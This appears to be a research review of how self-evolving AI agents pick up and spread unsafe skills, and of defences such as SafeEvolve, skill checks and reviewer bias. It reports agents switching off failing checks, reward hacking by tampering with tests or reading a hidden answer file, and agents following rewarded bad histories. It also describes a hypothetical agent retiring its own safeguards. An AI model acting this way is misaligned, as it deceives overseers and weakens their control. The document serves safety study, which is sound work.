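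Early exposure to harmful tasks also gave the unsafe skills more time to cause harm. When the harmful tasks came first, agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks they did while learning, compared with 19.8% when the harmful tasks came last.

Mixing harmless and harmful runs in the same update didn't help either. The rate in the final tasks was 48.0% with fully mixed updates and 46.0% with separate ones.

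An evolution method usually edits a skill in response to a particular problem, so nothing prompts it to change an unsafe step that causes no visible problem. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with repeated rewriting, models that received no feedback mostly kept the items they would have written themselves. A shortcut that models readily produce, such as switching off a failing check, may therefore survive rewriting better than an unusual one.

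Tests can strengthen this effect if they reject edits that remove the flaw. Suppose each edit has a 10% chance of accidentally dropping an unsafe step. After 20 edits, the step has a 12% chance of surviving (0.9²⁰). But suppose the score falls whenever the step is missing, so a check on the score rejects four out of five edits that drop it. The chance of losing the step then falls to 2% per edit, and its chance of surviving 20 edits rises to 67% (0.98²⁰).

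### Does retrieval favour skills that work?

If retrieval ranks skills by success rate, an unsafe shortcut that increases that rate will move up the ranking. The sales report skill, for example, would rank above a safer one that stopped at every mismatch.

Of the methods Mao and colleagues tested, only SkillClaw ranks skills by their success rate. AutoSkill and SkillsVote search for skills that resemble the task, Hermes has the model choose from a list of descriptions, EvoSkill loads every active skill, and SkillOpt keeps a single document. With Claude Code and OpenClaw, SkillClaw led to harm in at most one of 75 final tasks, perhaps because it wrote few unsafe skills. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranking by success makes an unsafe skill more likely to spread.

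Research on SafeEvolve, a protective system, shows that agents keep returning to harmful skills. SafeEvolve normally retires a skill after two harmful uses. When its developers switched this rule off on OpenClaw, the agent later retrieved 144 of the 150 skills that had reached that limit.

### Copying between skills and agents

The evidence that unsafe steps spread from one skill to another is less direct, because Mao and colleagues did not trace copies between skills.

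The nearest evidence comes from agents that share code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with small models that had learned in training to pass tests by interfering with the testing process instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They then showed other agents, which had not had that training, programs from these models that had passed the tests for different tasks.

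Some models copied the trick far more often than others. After seeing ten programs from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9% of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's programs. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the trick. But on tasks the agents usually couldn't solve honestly, it persisted in several chains after its original source was gone. If skill libraries behave similarly, unsafe steps should spread most easily where the proper method often fails, which in the invented company would be the months when the totals disagree.

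Copies also make a step harder to lose. In the earlier example, a step had a 12% chance of surviving 20 edits. If the original and three copies each go through 20 edits independently, at least one survives about 40% of the time.

### Learning shortcuts from good ratings

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, harmful tasks led the agent towards the unsafe procedure. In ordinary work, an agent may find a harmful shortcut without anyone suggesting it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this deployment-time reward hacking. The agent notices which past actions earned good feedback and repeats them in situations where they harm the user or the company.

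One study tested seven models on 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases with the history and in none without it.

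The researchers had written these histories to make the shortcut look attractive, so the rate measures how easily models follow a misleading record, not how often such a record would form. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues let one develop by itself. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and took the same kind of safety test every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one simulation with one model, but it shows how a single rewarded mistake can become a general rule.

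Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The table shows the share of unsafe responses for four of these models before and after adding the histories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
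| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 30% |

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested became less safe except Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rates were zero, so following a bad record is not inevitable. MiniMax-M2.1, an earlier version of the model behind all of Mao and colleagues' agents, had rates typical of the models tested.

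Telling the agent to treat past experience with caution gave only partial protection. In Shao and colleagues' test, a reminder that memories were "for reference only" reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. In Liu and colleagues' test, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models became less safe in sales with the reminder.

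### Tools that were safe enough the first time

Some skills are small programs, and a program that is harmless in one task can be dangerous in another. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool. The second could expose a security weakness, for example because someone might have tampered with a file. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

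The tool itself was insecure in slightly more than half of these cases. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without performing a check the new task required. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help someone identify a patient.

Liu and colleagues found unsafe tool reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every misleading history but still reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, so resistance to one kind of misevolution doesn't imply resistance to another.

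### Harmless experience and harmful requests

An agent can become less safe even if everything it has saved is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models with fixed weights saved workflows or lessons from ordinary web and household tasks. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. With workflows saved in advance, all seven carried out more of these requests on each of three benchmarks than they did without them.

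Longer prompts can themselves change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of about the same length. The table shows the share of 100 harmful browser requests that each model carried out when it learned while it worked.

| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
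| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience, not its length, therefore made the difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to execution bias. Records of completed tasks contain many examples of how to proceed but few of when to stop. Retrieving more of these records at once made the agents less safe.

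Part of the measured decline in safety occurred because the agents became more competent. On household tasks, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe responses, depending on the model, happened mainly because past examples showed the agent how to format its plan correctly. The earlier responses had counted as safe because the agent failed to produce a usable plan, not because it chose to refuse. On web tasks, better formatting explained at most 17% of the changes.

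None of the models returned to its original level of safety as it gained more harmless experience. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-32B carried out rose slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%.

Saving examples of refusals reduced the problem but made agents refuse harmless requests too. Agents that also saved successful runs of harmful tasks became even less safe.

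Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that saved strategies from ordinary software repairs. After three rounds of learning, the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### Why the results on harmless experience differ

These findings seem to conflict with Mao and colleagues' control, in which agents with only harmless experience caused harm in just 1.5% of the final tasks. But the experiments measured different things:

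| | Mao and colleagues' control | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learned from | Harmless tasks | Harmless tasks |
| What it then had to do | More harmless tasks | Harmful requests |
| What counted as unsafe | Harm that nobody had asked for | Carrying out the request |
| Result | Harm was rare | Agents carried out more requests |

Both results can be true of the same library. Harmless runs may teach an agent to act more readily without teaching it any harmful procedure. That readiness causes little trouble until someone makes a request the agent should refuse. Mao and colleagues' control contained no harmful requests, so it could not have revealed the effect.

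The agents also stored different material. Mao and colleagues' agents used skill files, while Zhao and colleagues' used workflows and short lessons. An experiment that gave one library both kinds of final task would show whether the difference in storage matters.

Accumulated text can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The attacks' success rate was 3 to 20 percentage points lower than with the original instructions, though the smallest drop represents only one attack. Safety was the subject of 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts, which may explain the improvement.

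### Can't someone just delete the files?

A sceptic might reply that this kind of entrenchment is mild, because a skill file is easier to correct or delete than a procedure stored in a model's weights.

The experiments partly support this view. Mao and colleagues' agents caused almost no harm with an empty library, so deleting the library would have removed nearly all the harm. By contrast, Shao and colleagues studied a model that had become less safe by training itself on problems it had generated. Further safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before the self-training.

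But someone has to find the unsafe skill before deleting it. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a model rated how legitimate each unsafe step looked, on a scale where 4 out of 5 meant that only a reviewer focused on security would object. The unsafe skills that AutoSkill wrote averaged between 3.99 and 4.15, depending on the agent. Someone checking whether the sales report skill was clear and complete might approve it because its unsafe step could look legitimate too.

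Even a review focused on safety can miss the cause of harm. With EvoSkill on Codex, the agent caused harm in at least 25.3% of the final tasks but loaded a skill that the judge had rated unsafe in only 13.3%. EvoSkill loads every active skill, so in many of the harmful tasks the judge had apparently found none of the loaded skills unsafe. Their instructions may have seemed acceptable when the judge reviewed them but led to harm in a particular task.

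Agents may also save what they learn outside their skill files. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored information from the forum in its current context, new text files, logs, program code, its core instructions and its skills. A reviewer who opened only the skills folder would miss the rest.

Deleting the whole library would avoid the search for unsafe steps, but the company would also lose the useful ones. A library is easier to repair than a set of weights once someone has found the problem, but the experiments give much less reason to think that the problem is easy to find.

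### A bad habit or a change in aims?

An agent that repeatedly causes harm may have acquired a harmful goal, or it may be repeating a procedure recommended in its saved text. Removing the text can help distinguish the two. If the habit depends on the text, it should weaken or disappear. If the agent's aims have changed, it might look for another way to reach the same harmful result, or pursue that result in unrelated tasks.

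In the experiments with skills and saved experience, the agents repeated habits while the models' weights stayed fixed. Mao and colleagues' agents caused almost no harm without a skill library. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with other text of the same length, the rates for browser requests returned close to their original level. Neither experiment found an agent trying to preserve an unsafe skill or reach its result by other means, but neither was designed to look for this.

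In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) observed a similar habit within a single long session. Models played ten word-guessing games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A hidden file contained the answer to each game. Once GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games. Roth and colleagues call this addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where to find the answer. The models that cheated once may also have been more inclined to cheat from the start.

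Liu and colleagues place their memory tests under "uncontrolled AI R&D", which they define as models secretly pursuing different objectives from the ones they appear to follow. For those tests, they report the share of responses that were unsafe. A model could raise that share without any secret objective, for example by offering unnecessary refunds because similar refunds earned high ratings.

For the invented company, an experiment could help tell the two apart. The maintainer could remove the sales report skill and everything derived from it, extend the deadline, and give the agent a month's data in which the totals disagree. If the agent investigates the difference, the old behaviour probably came from the saved procedure and the pressure to finish on time. If it hides the mismatch even though it gains nothing by doing so, the maintainer would have reason to look for a problem in the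 model.

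## What keeps unsafe skills out, and what does it cost?

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, a defence against the unsafe skills in their experiments. It wraps around an existing evolution method and checks skills when the method writes them and again when the agent uses them. In their test, it prevented about four fifths of the later harm, but the agent finished fewer useful tasks.

### How SafeEvolve works

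1. The evolution method proposes a skill. A model acting as a critic reads the proposal with its lineage, which here includes past edits, audits and results of use. The critic gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
2. A second component, the deleter, can cut those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it can't add anything. The edited skill replaces the proposal only if it still loads and the critic scores it as less risky. If two attempts fail, the original proposal enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
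3. Retrieval ranks skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk.
4. When a task ends in harm, the system counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task.
5. The system retires a skill after two harmful uses or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires a skill whose usefulness is below 0.35 after two uses.

The critic would probably mark step 3 of the sales report skill, which is the instruction to skip a failed comparison with the ledger. The deleter could remove that line but couldn't replace it with "stop and ask the finance team". The skill would then still include comparing the totals but have no instruction for when they differ, so the agent might switch off the check on its own, as it did in March.

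The ranking also lets usefulness make up for risk. A skill with a usefulness of 0.95 and a risk of 0.55 scores 0.40, so it ranks above a harmless skill with a usefulness of 0.35.

A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to protect useful work. The deleter must keep the skill's structure and harmless steps, and the agent then replays a small set of harmless tasks with the repaired skill. If the agent completes too few, the system rejects the repair and can quarantine the original skill. The system also phases out skills that cause harm in use, first lowering their rank, then quarantining them and finally retiring them.

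### What the protection cost

Mao and colleagues tested both versions on the agent OpenClaw with two evolution methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They also tested two security tools made for OpenClaw. SecureClaw tightens the agent's setup using fixed rules, and ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate watcher. In another condition, they maintained the library by usefulness alone, without information about harm. Each condition had 150 final tasks, 75 per method, all harmless.

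| Protection | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness alone | 46 | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| ClawKeeper | 38 | 11 (7.3%) | 89 (59.3%) |
| SecureClaw | 37 | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |

SafeEvolve clearly reduced harm compared with no protection, but the protected conditions differed much less from one another. SafeEvolve had six fewer harmful tasks than maintenance by usefulness alone, and the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. SafeEvolve and its variant differed by only two harmful tasks.

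The totals are small enough for the judge model's mistakes to matter. In a sample that people had also labelled, it flagged 12 of 270 harmless runs as harmful. At that rate, it would flag about seven of 150 harmless tasks, one more than SafeEvolve's total. The true false-alarm rate was probably lower, because the sample deliberately included borderline cases and the judge model found almost no harm when agents had no skills.

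The loss of useful work is easier to see. SafeEvolve completed 47 fewer useful tasks than maintaining skills by usefulness alone. Taking the counts at face value, it lost about eight useful tasks for each harmful one it avoided. SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures, although the agent using it loaded unsafe skills more than twice as often. This would matter if someone copied the skill library to an agent without SecureClaw.

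Mao and colleagues report that SafeEvolve kept useful completion within 0.4 points of the unprotected system during the learning period, but completion fell by 12.7 points on the final tasks. SafeEvolve also did little to stop the agent from carrying out harmful tasks during the learning period. The agent completed the harm in 66.0% of them, compared with 70.4% without protection.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different method. The saved refusals made their agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

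### When usefulness is enough

The averages hide a large difference between the two evolution methods. The next table gives the number of tasks out of 75.

| Protection | AutoSkill, harm | AutoSkill, useful | EvoSkill, harm | EvoSkill, useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 50 | 21 | 30 |
| Usefulness alone | 12 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 6 | 47 | 2 | 31 |
| SafeEvolve | 5 | 35 | 1 | 26 |

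With EvoSkill, maintenance by usefulness removed all the recorded harm, and the agent completed more tasks than with either version of SafeEvolve. With AutoSkill, the same maintenance made the agent more useful but no safer. This is probably because EvoSkill's unsafe skills also worked poorly, so checking for usefulness caught them, while AutoSkill's unsafe steps were inside skills that worked well, such as the sales report skill.

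### What retirement added

Mao and colleagues also removed one part of SafeEvolve at a time:

| Version | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| No deleter | 12 | 11 | 67 |
| Harm not counted against skills | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| No retirement for safety | 26 | 8 | 91 |

When it didn't retire skills for safety, the agent completed 30 more useful tasks (20 percentage points) and caused harm in two more (1.3 points). Twice as many tasks loaded an unsafe skill, but few of the extra loads led to harm. On these counts, retirement was worthwhile only if one harmful task was worse than losing 15 useful ones. That may be true of leaked passwords but not of a badly named file. The 15-to-1 ratio is also very uncertain, because a difference of two harmful tasks could easily be chance.

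The rule for blaming skills may explain much of the cost. In the full system, 209 tasks ended in harm after the agent had retrieved at least one skill. Judging by the harm rates Mao and colleagues report, at most 26 of these were benign tasks, and the rest were built to lead to harm. The system could therefore drop a good skill because the agent had it loaded during two such tasks. EvoSkill loads every active skill, so two tasks that end in harm could make it drop its whole library. In total, 169 skills reached the limit of two harmful uses, and the agent never retrieved any of them again.

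Useful completion fell by 13 tasks when the system stopped counting harm against skills, which doesn't fit this explanation, because the system should then have retired fewer skills. Each version built its own skill library from new runs, so some of the differences between rows probably come from which skills the agent happened to write.

### Keeping new skills out until they pass

SafeEvolve's critic can't block a new skill by itself. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system in which the agent can't see a new skill until it passes three checks. First, a program checks the skill's format. The agent then attempts tasks that weren't used to write the skill, with and without it, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. Finally, a model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe operations. A further step admits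 only skills that improve results when the agent uses them together.

The agent learned from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. Without checks, its success rate rose to 62% in the third round and fell to 50% by the fifth, when the library held 179 skills. With the checks, it reached 72% using a library of 37 skills. These scores overstate both systems' performance because they come from the tasks the agent learned from. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, the gap was smaller: 69.0% with the checks and 65.5% without them.

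Removing the test on separate tasks lowered the final score by ten points, and removing the model's review lowered it by four. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* likewise found that libraries usually do better when a new skill has to pass a stronger check than the agent's own recommendation. But the score measures success, so it doesn't show how many unsafe skills the model's review caught.

One reason to check skills early is that removing harmful ones later worked badly. When Shang and colleagues deleted eight harmful skills from the unchecked library, the agent recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since the third round. It recovered 6.7 points when they also deleted everything written under the influence of those eight.

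### Can the author judge its own skill?

The agent that wrote a skill knows best why each step is there, but it may judge its own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action in two settings, once as something the model had apparently just done and once as something to review in a new conversation.

Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one coding test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files when the code seemed to be their own. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 right after committing it.

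The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. It mostly affected bad work, which is where a reviewer matters most. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help. Developers can also miss the bias when they test a reviewer on stored examples, because the reviewer didn't write them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Starting a new session for the review is therefore an easy precaution. Hiding who wrote the skill may also help, though the evidence is mixed. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something was not enough to produce the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels changed scores when ten models judged sets of constraints for stories. The models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled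 as another's, whoever had produced it. Without labels, their preference for their own work disappeared. The two experiments used very different material, but neither gives a reason to show the reviewer the author's name.

### Do other models share the same blind spots?

Using a different model as the judge avoids having a model assess its own recent actions, but the judge may have learned the same mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of samples of models' behaviour. The model ratings tended to agree with what the rated model reported about itself, while the human ratings did not. Adding more judges evens out their individual quirks but leaves any bias they all share. If every judge regards switching off a failing check as ordinary troubleshooting, their unanimous approval of a skill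 that does so is little evidence that the skill is safe.

What a judge model is asked can matter more than which model is used. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied instructions that weaken human oversight, for example by telling an agent to act without approval or bypass a safeguard. They estimate that about one in 17 of 1.53 million public English-language skills contains such an instruction. Most of these instructions are there for convenience, and some are reasonable in context, but 70.1% apply unconditionally.

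Sanko and Tian then compared two security scanners with GPT-5.4 on 400 passages, 61 of which loosened oversight. Both scanners could call GPT-5.4, but they scanned for attacks.

| Reviewer | Loosening instructions caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| NVIDIA's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about oversight | 61% | 71% |

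Neither scanner caught any of the instructions to skip a safeguard, which is the kind of flaw the sales report skill has. In addition, 23% of the flags from NVIDIA's scanner were on instructions that tightened oversight, so a maintainer who deleted whatever it flagged would remove some of the library's protections. Even with the better question, GPT-5.4 missed about two in five.

### What people look for

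People know things that a model may not, such as what a company's auditors require, but they can also look for danger in the wrong place. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) gave cybersecurity students three skills with harmless scripts. The danger was in the instructions and settings, one of which let the agent act without asking for consent. Students who found nothing wrong in the script tended to conclude that the skill was safe.

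Eleven of the 22 students answered the surveys. When asked before the exercise what they would check in a skill, only one mentioned reading its instructions. Afterwards, ten said a scanner had added something to their own inspection, such as an exact line or a risk they had missed. The students had to record a recommendation before seeing the scanner's result, so it couldn't replace their judgment at first, but some then only repeated what it found. This was a small classroom pilot without a comparison group, and it measured the students' confidence, not how many unsafe skills they caught. Instructors rather than agents wrote the skills, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about reviewing an agent's work.

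Mao and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence. They had three people label about 100 skills that agents had written. A model judge with a detailed scoring guide agreed with the majority on 91% of them, but it missed five of the 40 that people considered unsafe. Reviewers may also need more than the text, since graduate students in Yi and colleagues' experiment judged edits much more accurately when they could see the regression tests.

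Relying on users to correct the public skills they copy is risky. Sanko and Tian found that 92% to 97% of edited copies left the original's instructions about oversight unchanged. A reviewer who corrects a widely copied skill at its source can do more than hundreds of later users who edit their own copies without fixing the problem.

### Why safety tests must come from outside

SafeEvolve-UP's replay of harmless tasks can preserve a flaw, just as a regression suite built from past runs can. If the deleter removed the instruction to skip the check, the agent would send fewer sales reports on time. The old scorer would give it a lower score, and the system could reject a good repair.

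The test therefore has to be based on the company's own rule about matching the ledger, and it needs at least two cases. The agent must send the report when the figures match and hold it back when they differ. An agent that sends everything fails the second case, and one that stays safe by refusing everything fails the first.

The safety rule should also be a separate condition for admission. If the system subtracts risk from usefulness, a skill can make up for a false report by producing it faster. Requiring the agent to pass every safety test before the system compares usefulness prevents this.

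Passing a few cases proves little about rare failures. When an agent breaks a rule in none of n independent tests, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is roughly:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 30 clean tests, the agent could still break the rule in up to about 10% of similar tasks. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean tests. The tests should vary in wording, figures and sources of pressure. The evolution method shouldn't be able to read or change them, because it could then write a skill that recognises the test.

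The reviewers also need to be tested with planted defects, as *The Blind Curator* recommends for judges. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) considers a reviewer untested if it has only approved work. A maintainer could plant the old sales procedure among new proposals and check that the reviewer notices the skipped comparison.

Under these measures, people at least help choose the rules. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists as an open question whether a system that repeatedly modifies itself can stay safe when people have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

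### Who may retire a safeguard?

The power to retire harmful skills can also remove the skills that prevent harm. Suppose the company adds a skill called "ledger-stop", which makes the agent hold any report whose total doesn't match. Using the same figures as before, the agent passes 70% of months with this safeguard and 90% without it. The estimated effect is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.077. TrackRL's test for a harmful skill would give:

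−0.20 + 2 × 0.077 = −0.046

The result is below zero, so a system using this rule would retire the safeguard as harmful and bar similar skills from returning. The statistics would be sound, but the scorer would have counted honest delays as failures.

SafeEvolve could make the same mistake in another way. It counts a harmful outcome against every skill the agent retrieved, including one that told the agent not to cause the harm. If the agent ignored "ledger-stop" twice, SafeEvolve would retire that skill. Both mistakes could happen without the agent wanting to escape its rules. An agent that did want to escape them could deliberately use the same power to remove a safeguard, for example by reporting that it was out of date.

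Ordinary editing can also remove a safeguard. The system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) has a model compare the old and new versions of a skill, partly because an edit can delete or weaken valid rules. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how acceptance tests lose redundant safeguards, and notes that a "masked" deletion can pass checks of behaviour under the current model. If the company's present model compares the totals even without an instruction to do so, a test won't reveal that someone has removed the instruction. The loss may appear only when the company switches to another model.

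Retesting after each change of model would catch some of these losses. A more direct protection is to stop the evolution method from editing the safeguard. One condition in *Masked Erosion* does this by restoring the safety text from the previous version. But a locked rule can go out of date, so someone outside the agent must be able to correct it.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time, and keeping control of learning separate from control of consequential actions. Being able to write a skill shouldn't give an agent permission to do what the skill describes. The same separation can apply to retiring skills. The agent could quarantine an ordinary skill by itself, because a mistake is easy to reverse, but it could only propose changes to a safeguard. A person or a separately controlled program would decide whether to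 accept them, using tests the agent can't edit.

Even then, a skill is an unreliable place to keep an important rule, since the agent may fail to retrieve or follow it. The invented company could instead set its email system to block any sales report without a matching ledger total. That control would still work if the agent retired every skill in its library.
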